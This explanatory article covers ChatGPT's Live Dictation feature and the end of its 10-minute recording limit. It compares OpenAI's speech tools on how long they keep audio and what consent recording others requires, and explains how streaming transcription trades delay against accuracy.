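# ChatGPT's Live Dictation and the end of its 10-minute recording limit

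## What OpenAI changed in November 2026

Dictation lets users speak a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, instead of typing it. The user presses a microphone icon in the message box and talks. According to OpenAI's help page *Voice Dictation*, the recording goes to OpenAI's models, which transcribe it into text that the user can edit before sending. ChatGPT then treats the message like a typed one. ChatGPT Voice is a separate feature for spoken conversation, in which the chatbot answers aloud.

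On Wednesday 18 November 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new version called Live Dictation. Text now appears while the user is still talking, and recordings can run longer than 10 minutes.

### The old procedure and the new one

| Step | Earlier dictation | Live Dictation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Press the microphone icon and talk | The same |
| Length of one recording | 10 minutes at most | No 10-minute limit |
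| First sight of the text | After the recording ends and the models have transcribed it | During the recording |
| Showing or hiding the text while talking | Not possible, since no text exists yet | Tap or click the waveform |
| Correcting | In the message box, before sending | The same |

Previously, users had to finish an audio message before the models could start turning it into text, as Europa Press reported in *ChatGPT transcribe lo que dice el usuario a medida que habla* (2026). Recordings were also capped at 10 minutes, a limit that Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Now Transcribes as You Talk*, calls easy to hit for someone talking through a long prompt, a meeting summary or a first draft. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, 10 minutes comes to roughly 1,500 words. Few questions to a chatbot run that long, but a spoken draft easily can, and anyone with more to say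 had to start a second recording.

Users start the new version the same way. During recording, the screen shows a waveform, a moving picture of the sound, and tapping or clicking it shows or hides the transcript. Faisal describes a transcript that builds up on the screen from the start, whereas Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT, arriva Live Dictation*, an Italian report, describes live text that opens with a tap. Someone who sees only a waveform can therefore tap it to check whether they have the new version.

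Users still can't edit the transcript until they stop recording and it appears in the message box, where, according to Punto Informatico, they can correct, cut and rethink it. Live text lets them see mistakes sooner. Aubard (2026), in *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?*, gives the example of a long message in which the software gets a contact's name wrong. Before the change, the speaker would discover the error only after finishing, and might have to redo a whole passage. Now a speaker who notices it in the second minute can stop there, or continue and fix it later.

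Someone who dictates two sentences at a time and never opens the live transcript will notice, at most, a shorter pause before the words appear in the text box.

### Who gets it, and when

OpenAI announced the change on 18 November in its release notes and in a post on X. Europa Press and Aubard, who worked from the release note, both report that it covers every ChatGPT plan, including free accounts, on iOS, Android, the web and the desktop app. Aubard adds that the rollout is worldwide. Not every OpenAI speech tool is available to free accounts. Audio uploads, added on 6 October 2026, require a paid subscription or workspace, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

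OpenAI is releasing the feature to every plan gradually, so not every account will get it on the same day. Aubard notes that OpenAI gave no activation date for individual accounts. Three days after the announcement, Faisal found no completion date and no way for users to get the feature sooner. The new version can also reach one of a person's devices before another. Batista (2026), in *ChatGPT libera ditado ao vivo sem limite de 10 minutos*, attributes such differences to the gradual release and suggests checking for an app update. The simplest test, from Aubard, is to start a dictation and see whether text appears.

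### "Faster and more reliable"

OpenAI's post on X, which Punto Informatico reproduces, opens with "Dictation in ChatGPT is getting faster and more reliable." The evidence for "faster" is different from the evidence for "more reliable."

OpenAI wrote that users would spend less time waiting for a message to finish transcribing. This is believable, because if the models transcribe during the recording, less work remains when the speaker stops. The saving should matter most for long recordings. OpenAI did not give transcription times for the old version or the new one, so nobody outside the company can tell from the announcement how large the saving is.

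OpenAI did not say what it meant by "more reliable." The phrase could mean that fewer recordings fail or disappear, which would be measured by the share of recordings that produce no usable text. It could also mean that the text contains fewer errors, which would be measured by the share of words the software gets wrong. Faisal reports that OpenAI published no performance figures, so no one can check the claim against the earlier version. Punto Informatico calls it a generic promise that people can judge only by using the feature.

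For the TechRadar feature *I talked to ChatGPT all day instead of typing and enjoyed it*, Schwartz (2026) spent a day speaking to the chatbot and liked it more than expected. This is some evidence that the feature is pleasant to use, but it doesn't show whether the new version makes fewer mistakes than the old one. Testing that would require running the same recordings through both versions.

An earlier model update makes casual comparison even less reliable. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new speech-to-text model for dictation on all plans, which it said improved accuracy across languages and accents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — บันทึกประจำรุ่น* (2026), the Thai edition of the release notes, describes a behind-the-scenes update that didn't change how people use dictation. Someone who last dictated in the spring and finds the text better in November may be noticing the June model. In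 its November post, OpenAI mentioned only the live text and the shorter wait, not a new model.

### What the end of the 10-minute limit means

On recording length, OpenAI announced only that it had removed the 10-minute limit, but some of the coverage went further. Wright (2026), a report for the technology site Gizmodo, is headlined *ChatGPT’s New Live Dictation Feature Lets You Rant for as Long as You Want*, and Faisal writes that a recording can now run "as long as the thought does". Batista points out that OpenAI did not rule out other technical or usage restrictions.

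OpenAI used similar wording on 15 October 2026, when it told Plus and Pro subscribers that there was no longer a fixed limit on the number of Sites, the web pages they can build in ChatGPT. It added that usage and storage limits still applied. The launch reports on Live Dictation quote no such caveat from the company, and they neither give a new maximum nor confirm that there is none. Someone planning to dictate for an hour, or about 9,000 words at the same pace, has no official figure to rely on.

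Other things can also end or spoil a long recording. Batista mentions that the internet connection and sound quality can affect the result. Under the old cap, a failed recording could lose at most 10 minutes of speech. Now that the cap is gone, users with something long and hard to repeat would do well to split it into several recordings at natural breaks, and to try a long recording first with material they wouldn't mind losing.

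### The launch in OpenAI's work on speech

Live Dictation followed a larger release on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI presented a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time and made them the basis of ChatGPT Voice. In the announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the company said that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation".

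That figure shows that people commonly use ChatGPT by speaking, but it combines at least two features, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 150 million used dictation. It also dates from four months before the November launch, so it does not measure interest in the new version.

Live Dictation could also be confused with the "Live" option in ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's feature for spoken conversation. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* uses "Live" for the Voice option that can listen and talk at once. Live Dictation does not talk back. OpenAI presented the GPT-Live models as the ones that run Voice, and its November post did not connect them with dictation.

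The post on X included a short demonstration video, which Wright describes. An actor uses Live Dictation to ramble about his relationship with a close friend, then asks ChatGPT to organise what he said into bullet points for a best man's speech. Wright took the example, which is full of personal detail about two people, as a sign of how OpenAI expects people to use the tool. On 19 November 2026, the day after the launch, Wright raised a privacy concern that has persisted since: without the 10-minute limit, people may tell the chatbot more about themselves than they would type, and OpenAI may gain training data from what they say.

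## Choosing between dictation, Voice, meeting recording and audio upload

Dictation is one of five ways to give ChatGPT spoken input. ChatGPT Voice is for spoken conversation. Record mode records a meeting or voice note on a Mac, then produces a transcript and summary. The Meetings plugin, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, takes notes during a meeting. Audio upload, launched a week later, is for existing recordings.

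The record mode details below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, and the upload details come from its *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. "Live" is the main Voice option.

| Tool | Output | Length or usage limit | Plans and devices | Tells speakers apart? | What happens to the audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Text to edit and send | No 10-minute limit; no published maximum | All plans; iOS, Android, web, desktop app | For one speaker | OpenAI keeps it with the chat |
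| ChatGPT Voice (Live) | Spoken answers and a rough transcript | Per 24 hours: limited on Free, 3 hours on Go and Plus, 15 hours on $100 Pro, unlimited on $200 Pro within abuse rules | All plans; iOS, Android, web; separate limits in the desktop app | For one-on-one conversation | OpenAI keeps clips for 30 days |
| Record mode | Transcript and summary | 4 hours a session | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Edu; macOS app | Yes, with labels the user can rename | OpenAI deletes it after transcription |
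| Meetings plugin (beta) | Summary with action items | None given at launch | Pro and Business; macOS app | Not stated at launch | OpenAI deletes it once the notes are ready |
| Audio upload | Transcript, summary or answers about the file | 6 minutes a recording with GPT-6 Instant; 512 MB a file | Paid plans; varies by app version and region | Unreliably | Depends on where the user's file is stored |

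### Whether record mode is still available

OpenAI has raised the session limit for record mode, so sources give different figures. The limit was 120 minutes in July 2025, when Plus subscribers first got the feature, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Gets Record Mode on Mac for Meeting Transcription* (2025). OpenAI's help page now lists 4 hours. A session that reaches the limit stops automatically, and ChatGPT turns the recording into notes.

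Record mode may no longer be available on every eligible account. The help page lists it for the plans in the table but gives no calendar date. The Meetings plugin does much of the same work, but OpenAI did not mention retiring record mode when it announced the plugin. The quickest check is to open the macOS app and look for a Record button at the bottom of a chat. If the button is missing, the app may need an update. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, record mode is off until the workspace owner enables it.

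### What happens to the audio

OpenAI deletes meeting audio after transcription in record mode. With the Meetings plugin, it deletes the audio once the notes are ready, and nobody can replay it afterwards. OpenAI keeps dictation audio for as long as the chat is in the user's history, under a rule it published before the November launch.

This difference mattered less when dictated recordings were limited to 10 minutes. Now someone who dictates a 40-minute account of a family dispute may leave the full recording of their voice on OpenAI's servers, while record mode on a Mac would leave only text.

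A written version of the meeting remains after the audio is deleted, and it can still be sensitive. Record mode's transcripts and summaries follow the same retention settings as other conversations, and OpenAI removes them within 30 days after the user deletes the conversation, unless the law requires it to keep them. In a company's workspace, the administrator sets the retention policy, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Enterprise and Edu organisations can also collect the transcripts through OpenAI's Compliance API, a software connection for overseeing their members' use of ChatGPT.

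Early deletion also leaves no original recording to check the transcript against. People who need someone's exact words should make a separate recording, with permission.

OpenAI has published two different rules for how long it keeps Voice audio. According to OpenAI's *Using voice* (2025), a training article last updated in May 2026, the company keeps clips for as long as the chat exists. The current help page gives 30 days, and is the better guide because it covers a voice model that OpenAI released in October. The exception is Standard, an older Voice option, whose audio OpenAI deletes after transcription unless the user has chosen to share recordings for training.

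However, OpenAI will retire Standard and another older option, Advanced, on 11 December 2026, according to the Filipino edition of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*. Live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced until the newer models can handle them. After that date, Voice will have no option that deletes the audio straight after transcription.

### Two alternatives outside ChatGPT

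Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has dictation in its mobile apps. Anthropic deletes the recording after converting it to text and does not train its models on the user's voice, according to its *What personal data is collected when using dictation*. The same is true of its commercial products. In both cases, the text stays in the chat under the usual retention periods.

The other alternative is the phone's built-in dictation. Its microphone key is on the keyboard, while ChatGPT's microphone icon is in the message box, and both may be on screen at once. Keyboard dictation types into whichever app is open. If that app is ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the text once the user sends it, but never the audio.

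The company that makes the phone's software may still receive the audio. Recent iPhones process ordinary dictation on the device in many languages, and Apple does not receive the audio unless the user has agreed to share recordings to improve Siri and Dictation. Dictating into a search box is an exception, and some languages still depend on Apple's servers. On Android, whether the audio leaves the device depends on the phone and the keyboard app. Google's keyboard, Gboard, can transcribe on the device on Pixel phones, and on many others once the user has downloaded a language for offline use.

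Users can test their phone by switching on flight mode, making sure Wi-Fi is off, and dictating a sentence into a notes app. If the words appear, the phone can transcribe that language without sending audio to a server. It may still send audio when it is online, so the keyboard's privacy settings are worth checking too.

### A two-line question

Dictation suits a short question. Forty words take about 16 seconds to say, and the user can correct a misheard name or number before sending. Keyboard dictation works just as well here and doesn't give OpenAI a recording.

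Voice is better for someone who wants to hear the answer, has their hands full or expects to ask several follow-up questions. OpenAI recommends Voice for back-and-forth conversation, and dictation for prompts the user wants to review before sending. In Voice, ChatGPT starts answering before the user can correct what it heard, so a misheard street name may lead to a wrong answer and a second attempt.

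### A 25-minute spoken first draft

At 150 words a minute, 25 minutes of speech is about 3,750 words. Under the old 10-minute limit, this took three recordings. Live Dictation suits this job best for most people because it works on every plan and puts the speaker's own words into an editable text box.

The alternatives each have a drawback:

- **Voice** may interrupt. Users can ask it to wait until they want a response, but OpenAI warns that a long pause or a background sound may still set it off. Its transcripts are also not word-for-word records.
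- **Audio upload** has a 6-minute limit with GPT-6 Instant, so 25 minutes would mean five files.
- **Keyboard dictation** on an iPhone stops after about 30 seconds of silence, which is inconvenient for someone who pauses to think.

Record mode is a good second choice for people with a Mac and an eligible plan. OpenAI intends it for voice notes as well as meetings, and users can pause and resume within one session. It transcribes during the recording, as Live Dictation now does, and adds a summary. It is better than dictation for people who don't want OpenAI to keep the audio. It works best in English, so drafts in other languages may need more correction.

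### A team meeting

Dictation is the wrong tool for a meeting because it is for one speaker and produces a single message from the user. If four people spoke, their remarks would appear in one block of text under the user's name, with nothing to show who promised to do what.

This mistake is easier to make without the 10-minute limit. Previously, a phone left dictating on a table would have stopped early in the meeting. Now it may go on recording everyone in the room, and OpenAI will keep their voices with the user's chat. Someone dictating at home or in an open-plan office can also record another person by accident if that person starts talking. Opening the live text helps because the user may see a colleague's words there in time to stop recording.

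Record mode is the better choice for a full transcript. MacRumors reported that it captures both the Mac's microphone and the call's audio, so it can cover people in the room and people joining remotely. When it can't identify someone by name, it uses a label such as "Speaker 1", which the user can change later. Users can also have it join meetings from their calendar, but only those with a Google Meet link. They have to start it themselves for Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Webex.

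The Meetings plugin is better for a team that mainly wants decisions and next steps. It saves a summary with action items in ChatGPT Space, a shared work area. The user can keep the summary private or share it, and can then ask ChatGPT to use it to update a project plan.

Both tools require a Mac. Someone on Windows or a phone can use the recorder in their meeting software, or dictate notes afterward, which takes a few minutes and records only their own voice. OpenAI suggests that sales teams dictate notes after meetings and that HR teams do so after candidate interviews.

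Record mode users should also check the "Reference record history" setting. When it is on, ChatGPT can draw on transcripts of past recordings in new conversations. This is useful for looking up what the team decided on Monday, but a colleague's confidential remark could also resurface in an unrelated chat. For some groups, the safest choice is to have no notetaker at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that software transcribing every video meeting might pose particular risks to journalists and activists.

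### Consent to recording other people

OpenAI tells record mode users to check local laws and "always get the right consents before recording others". The recording window also shows a reminder to ask for consent. OpenAI makes users responsible for following the law, which may be different where the other people on the call are.

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act lets a person taking part in a conversation record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states have a similar one-party rule, but about a dozen require everyone's consent, at least for some conversations.

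California is one of them. Section 632 of its Penal Code requires the consent of all parties to record a confidential conversation. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances suggest that someone in it wants it to stay among the participants, unless they should reasonably expect that others may overhear or record it. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in jail. Under a related section, anyone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

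A closed team meeting could easily count as confidential, while a talk to a public audience probably would not. The recording person's location does not settle which state's rule applies. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's all-party rule to calls with California clients that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia, a one-party state. For calls across state lines, the simplest safe policy is to get everyone's agreement.

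If someone secretly uses record mode, OpenAI doesn't solve the problem by deleting the audio afterwards, because section 632 covers the act of recording.

**European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no one-party rule. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a transcript that names them. An organisation that records a meeting needs a legal basis, such as consent. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so European regulators consider their consent unreliable in most cases. An employer may instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it must weigh them against the interests of the people it records.

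Whatever the legal basis, the organisation must tell participants who is collecting their data and why, how long it will be kept and who will receive it, including OpenAI if record mode is used. Recording discussion of someone's health, religion or trade union membership needs a further justification. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, which might cover a private voice note but not a work meeting.

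Complying with the GDPR may not be enough, because national laws can be stricter. Under section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, recording someone's private speech without authorisation is an offence punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine.

In August 2025, Justin Brewer, a California resident without an Otter account, sued the transcription company Otter.ai in federal court in California. Brewer alleged that Otter's notetaker had recorded a video call without Brewer's consent and that the company used such recordings to train its software. The court later combined the case with similar suits as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Any later rulings will be listed on the court's docket.

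The case depends partly on whether one person's decision to use a notetaker can count as consent from everyone else on the call. Record mode raises the same question, and the others may have even less warning. Otter's notetaker usually appears in the list of participants, but when a user starts record mode by hand, it captures sound through that user's Mac, so people at the other end may see no sign of it.

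The person recording should ask for everyone's consent before starting, and ask again when someone joins late. They should name the tool, explain that OpenAI will process the audio, and say who will get the notes. If anyone objects, a participant can take notes by hand instead.

### An existing interview file

Audio upload is the obvious tool for a previously recorded interview, but it works easily only for short files. With GPT-6 Instant, a recording can last up to 6 minutes. The 512 MB size limit will rarely matter, since a typical MP3 of that size would run for almost nine hours.

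OpenAI tells users to choose GPT-6 and then Instant to transcribe an uploaded recording, because GPT-6.2 can't do it. Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and for programming, can't either, though a file may still attach and play in them. ChatGPT also rejects MP4 and WebM files that contain video, so someone who recorded a video call has to export the audio first. If a file uploads but won't transcribe with Instant selected, OpenAI suggests converting it to WAV.

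A 45-minute interview leaves three options:

1. **Upload the whole file.** ChatGPT may process it in sections if the account has Data Analysis, a tool for working on files. OpenAI promises only its best effort, and very long recordings may time out, so the user should check that the transcript reaches the end of the interview.
2. **Cut it into eight pieces.** Each can then stay under 6 minutes. It is best to cut between questions, and to check the speaker labels in every piece, since "Speaker 1" may not be the same person each time.
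3. **Use OpenAI's transcription API.** This separate service lets programmers send audio to OpenAI's models from their own software, and it has its own prices. For the older whisper-1 model, OpenAI's *Audio API FAQ* gives a limit of 25 MiB per request. At 64 kilobits a second, a 45-minute MP3 is about 22 MB and would fit. At twice that rate it would not. Newer models may have limits on duration or on the amount of data they can process.

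Trying to upload the whole file first takes the least work for a single interview. The API makes more sense for someone with dozens of interviews and some programming skill. Free users can't upload audio to ChatGPT, so they need another transcription tool.

Playing the interview aloud into Live Dictation is a poor way around these limits. The microphone would pick up noise from the room as well as the recording, the text would not separate the two speakers, and OpenAI would keep a copy of the interviewee's voice with the chat.

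OpenAI does not promise to delete uploaded files after transcription, although it does promise this for recordings made in record mode. If ChatGPT has saved a copy in Library or Space, its areas for stored files, the user has to delete that copy separately from the chat.

An interviewee who agreed to a recording may not have agreed to let an AI company process it. A researcher who promised to keep interviews on a university computer would break that promise by uploading one. If the agreement doesn't cover outside transcription services, the interviewer should ask the interviewee for permission before uploading the file, or transcribe it with software that runs on their own computer.

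## How speech becomes text while the user is still talking

ChatGPT's earlier dictation used batch transcription, which starts after the recording ends. Live Dictation shows words during the recording, so at least the text on the screen must come from streaming transcription, which processes short pieces of sound as they arrive.

OpenAI has not published a technical description of Live Dictation. However, it has detailed documentation for a streaming transcription service it sells to programmers, and researchers have measured several similar systems. These sources show how such a feature usually works.

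### From microphone to message box

A microphone turns a voice into an electrical signal, which the phone or computer measures thousands of times a second. Each measurement is called a sample. The example in OpenAI's *Realtime transcription*, a guide for programmers, uses 24,000 samples a second at two bytes each, so a second of speech takes up 48,000 bytes and 10 minutes takes up about 29 MB before compression.

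The app cuts the sound into short pieces and sends them one after another. The guide's sample code uses pieces of 9,600 bytes, which hold a fifth of a second of sound. At 150 words a minute, an average word lasts about 0.4 seconds, so each piece holds roughly half a word.

Words are hard to recognize from raw samples because the same word produces different numbers every time someone says it. Most systems therefore convert the samples into features first. Typically, the software takes overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, 100 times a second, and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A vowel then shows up as a few strong bands, and an "s" as a patch of high-frequency noise.

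The recognition model, a neural network trained on many recordings paired with their transcripts, turns these features into text. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the sound and the words so far. "Two", "too" and "to" sound the same, so the model has to use the surrounding words to choose between them.

OpenAI's service for programmers sends back new text a little at a time, and the app adds it to the screen. When the speaker finishes, the app sends a signal called a commit, and the service returns a final transcript. In ChatGPT, the final text goes into the message box, where the user can edit it. OpenAI hasn't said whether ChatGPT uses the same signals.

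### Why batch transcription has an advantage

A batch model can have the whole recording before it produces the first word, so it can use later sound to help transcribe earlier words. Suppose a speaker mentions a colleague called Siobhan in the first minute and spells the name in the third. A batch model can, in principle, use the spelling to get the first mention right, but a streaming model has to transcribe that mention about two minutes before it hears the spelling.

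Batch systems sometimes split a recording into parts instead of using it all at once. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells programmers to turn on automatic splitting for recordings over 30 seconds when they use OpenAI's speaker-labelling model. Most words in each part are still followed by several seconds of speech.

*Oído* (2026), a paper about speech recognition on a $5 chip, reports that one model made more errors in a streaming setting than with the full recording. The model's word error rate was 3.43% with the full recording, or between three and four errors for every 100 words spoken, and 6.14% when streaming. On a harder test, the rate rose from 7.78% to 13.23%.

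*Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) expresses this loss as a ratio, the batch-to-stream factor:

batch-to-stream factor = streaming word error rate ÷ batch word error rate

A factor of 1 means streaming doesn't reduce accuracy. The figures from *Oído* give factors of about 1.8 and 1.7, so streaming produced 70 to 80% more errors. The model is small and runs on very cheap hardware, and larger systems lose much less accuracy.

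In return, streaming shortens the wait after the speaker stops. *Oído* tested streaming on six short clips played at normal speed, and the final text arrived 4.1 to 11.1 seconds after the speech ended. Batch transcription of the same clips took 7.2 to 22.4 seconds.

The wait is far shorter in a data centre. OpenAI's current batch model runs about 34 times faster than real time, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*. At that speed, a 10-minute recording takes about 18 seconds and a 20-second question takes 0.6 seconds, plus the time to upload the audio. If ChatGPT's earlier dictation ran at a similar speed, Live Dictation removes roughly that wait.

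### Words that change on the screen

Words that appear during streaming are often provisional text, which later sound may still change. Suppose someone is dictating an address:

1. The software has received "meet me at four". This is a complete, ordinary sentence about a time, so it shows those words.
2. The next piece of sound contains "teen". The software replaces "four" with "fourteen".
3. "Oak Street" arrives, and the text becomes "meet me at fourteen Oak Street".

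"Four" was a reasonable first result because it matched all the sound the software had received. The software could have avoided the correction by waiting for another half-second of speech before showing the word.

Some systems can't revise text they have already produced. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) describes the standard streaming mode of Qwen3-ASR, a speech recognition model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every two seconds, the model processes all the sound so far but keeps its earlier text fixed. If the fixed text already contains the mistaken "four", the model has to continue from it.

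OpenAI tells programmers to decide how their apps will revise partial text when later additions correct it, and suggests measuring how often the text changes before it is final. It has not published that figure for Live Dictation or said when the words stop changing. It therefore makes sense to wait a second or two before worrying about a wrong word, and to judge the transcript by the version in the message box after the recording ends.

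### The trade-off between delay and accuracy

Streaming software can wait for a little more sound, called look-ahead, before it settles on a word. This gives the model more context, but the user sees the word later.

Suppose the software processes speech in half-second pieces, with half a second of look-ahead and 0.2 seconds of computing. If a word ends exactly where a piece ends, it appears 0.7 seconds after the speaker finishes saying it. If the word ends just after a new piece has begun, the software must also wait for the rest of that piece, so the delay is about 1.2 seconds.

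The table compares this with a faster and a slower setting. The numbers are illustrative and don't include the time data takes to travel over the internet.

| Length of piece | Look-ahead | Computing | Delay before a word appears | Later speech the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | None | 0.1 s | 0.1 to 0.3 s | Half a word at most |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 to 1.2 s | About 1 to 3 words |
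| 1 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 1.3 to 2.3 s | About 3 to 5 words |

The fastest setting could easily show "four" before the model receives the "teen" in "fourteen". The two slower settings would normally give the model the whole word first, but neither would help with a name that the speaker spells out two minutes later.

*Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* gives a formula for the longest delay:

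longest delay ≈ delay from pieces and look-ahead + (length of piece ÷ processing speed)

Processing speed here means how many times faster than real time the software runs. In the half-second example, the pieces and look-ahead add up to 1 second. Software running at 2.5 times real time needs 0.2 seconds to process each half-second piece, so the total is again 1.2 seconds. Faster computers shorten only the 0.2 seconds of processing. To reduce the other 1 second, engineers have to use shorter pieces or less look-ahead, which gives the model less sound to work with.

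OpenAI lets programmers choose among five delay settings, from "minimal" to "xhigh". It suggests "low" for live captions and "high" when accuracy matters more than immediate display. It does not give the settings in milliseconds, because the exact delay can vary. The launch reports on Live Dictation mention no such control for ChatGPT users.

### Three ways to build a streaming system

Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) tests a system that processes speech in short pieces with adjustable look-ahead. Errors fell steadily as the delay grew, and were lowest without streaming. At a delay of 400 milliseconds, excluding computing time, the English word error rate was 13.38%, about 1.14 times the 11.78% rate without streaming.

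In a 1,500-word draft, those rates would mean about 201 errors with streaming and 177 without. Alibaba used its own industrial recordings, which other researchers can't check. Both rates are high, and a clear voice in a quiet room may produce far fewer errors, so the gap between the rates is more informative than either rate alone.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a model that the French company Mistral built for streaming from the start. Many other streaming systems adapt a batch model by feeding it short pieces of audio. Mistral trained its model to match arriving sound with text at a chosen delay, and the part that processes the sound uses only what has already arrived.

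On FLEURS, a multilingual test, Mistral's streaming model was about as accurate as Whisper, OpenAI's widely used batch model, at a 480-millisecond delay and more accurate at 960 milliseconds. Streaming may still reduce accuracy, since Whisper is an older model and Mistral's newer batch model did better than the streaming one on the same test.

*Decode Early, Verify Late* still uses a model designed for complete recordings. The software drafts text while the person is speaking, then checks the draft once the utterance is complete. Much of the work is done by then, so the final text arrives sooner.

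With five recognition models, the word error rate stayed within 0.13 percentage points of ordinary batch transcription. Between 95 and 100% of the final transcripts matched the batch versions character for character. When the system handled one speaker at a time, the final transcripts arrived 1.5 to 7.3 times sooner. This design suits dictation because users can't edit until the recording ends. But the test measured separate utterances, so it provides little evidence about how the design would handle a 40-minute monologue.

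Better training can also reduce errors without adding delay. *Online Predictive Coding for Dual-Mode Self-Supervised Speech Model* (2026) describes one model for both batch and streaming use. When the model processed audio in 160-millisecond pieces with no look-ahead, a new training method cut its streaming errors by 6.8% on clear audiobook recordings and by 4.9% on harder ones.

Live text can therefore have a low error rate, but nobody can work out Live Dictation's rate from these results. OpenAI has not said which design it uses or how long its software waits.

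### What a long recording adds

The tests above mostly involve short stretches of speech. A recording of half an hour creates problems that hardly matter in a two-line question.

Reprocessing all the earlier sound takes more computation as a recording gets longer. Software that did this every two seconds would process about 25 hours of audio in total for a 10-minute recording and about 100 hours for a 20-minute one. Engineers avoid this by keeping only recent sound and text, or a compressed record of what came before. Then, if a speaker says a name in the second minute and repeats it in the thirtieth, the model may no longer have the first mention and may spell the name differently.

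Small delays and errors can build up during a long dictation. If a computer needs 1.1 seconds to process each second of speech, the text will be a minute behind after 10 minutes of speech. If the model uses its own earlier text as context, mishearing a name once also makes the same mistake more likely later.

In *Transcribing live call (starting stream on Twilio call)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reported growing delays and worse text after one to four minutes of a phone call. One person's experience with low-quality telephone audio is weak evidence about Live Dictation, but it shows why transcription that works well in the first minute may not work as well in the twentieth.

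Software often uses silence to decide where one stretch of speech ends. Cutting too early may split a sentence while the speaker is thinking, and waiting too long may delay the text. Some of OpenAI's older models began transcribing only after a pause or a commit from the app, as another programmer explained in *Realtime transcription messages flow is wrong*. Someone who talked without stopping might see no text until they went quiet. OpenAI's current streaming model returns text as speech arrives, but the app still has to mark where each stretch ends.

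Joining the stretches can also cause errors. *Decode Early, Verify Late* left one popular toolkit's live mode out of its comparison because it repeated earlier five-second segments in 48% of utterances on one test and 58% on another. A long draft could therefore repeat sentences that the speaker said only once.

If the phone loses its signal for 10 seconds, the app must store the audio from those seconds and send it later, or the transcript will have a gap. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of its release notes for business accounts, ChatGPT on iOS retries once if dictation fails because of a connection problem or timeout. A single retry may rescue a recording after a brief failure, but it can't help if the signal stays lost, as in a long tunnel.

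### Why a service might limit recording length

OpenAI has not explained why it limited recordings to 10 minutes or how it removed the limit.

Cost is an obvious consideration. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* lists a price for programmers of $0.017 a minute for live transcription, and its *GPT Transcribe* lists $0.0045 a minute for the batch model. An hour therefore costs $1.02 live and $0.27 in batch. These are prices for outside customers, so they don't show what dictation costs OpenAI. Still, a live service has to keep a connection open and computing power available for as long as the microphone is on, even if the user has forgotten to turn it off.

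File size can also limit the length of a recording. OpenAI's *Speech to text* lists a 25 MB upload limit for the API, which uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples a second would reach in less than nine minutes. Compressed recordings can be much longer. Streaming avoids the problem because the app never uploads one large file.

Streaming services have their own session limits, which vary widely. A session on OpenAI's Realtime API, a live audio service for programmers, can last 60 minutes, up from 30, according to the forum thread *Realtime API Session Timeout (Post GA)*. Speechmatics' *Limits* lists a maximum of 48 hours for the company's live service. The service also ends a session after an hour without audio, or after three minutes without either audio or a signal that the connection is still open.

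None of these figures is a limit on Live Dictation. An app can start a new session when one ends and join the transcripts, so a 60-minute session limit would not necessarily stop a 70-minute dictation.

### OpenAI's models for programmers

In late July 2026, OpenAI released two transcription models for use in other companies' software. GPT-Live-Transcribe is for live speech, while GPT-Transcribe is mainly for completed recordings, though it can also transcribe a live conversation one turn at a time.

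OpenAI published the live model's results in *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*. The batch results, which appear to be from the same tests, come from IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

| | GPT-Live-Transcribe | GPT-Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Common Voice, 22 languages | 19.70% | 19.27% |
| Error rate, real-world recordings, 9 languages | 9.60% | 8.98% |
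| Accuracy of meaning, without background information | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy of meaning, with background information | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Reports which language it detected | No | Yes |

On these figures, the live model makes about 2% more errors than the batch model on the first test and 7% more on the second. These gaps are smaller than those in Alibaba's results. But OpenAI did not say which delay setting it used, so the live model may have had more time than a dictation app would allow.

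Error rates depend heavily on the recordings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, The Decoder reports, while the same model scored 19.27% on Common Voice. Two products can therefore be compared only on results from the same test.

Background information can improve the text. Programmers can describe the recording, list the languages they expect, and supply names or technical terms that may come up. For a call about a medicine, an app could supply the drug's name. OpenAI warns programmers to check that these words don't appear in the transcript when nobody said them.

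GPT-Live-Transcribe does not provide speaker labels, word timestamps or confidence scores. Without confidence scores, an app that relied on this model alone could not highlight the words most likely to be wrong, so the user would have to find them by reading.

OpenAI will shut down five older transcription models on 26 February 2027, including whisper-1 and the company's speaker-labelling model, according to its *Realtime* reference page. For programmers starting a transcription project now, a newer model is the better choice if it has the features they need.

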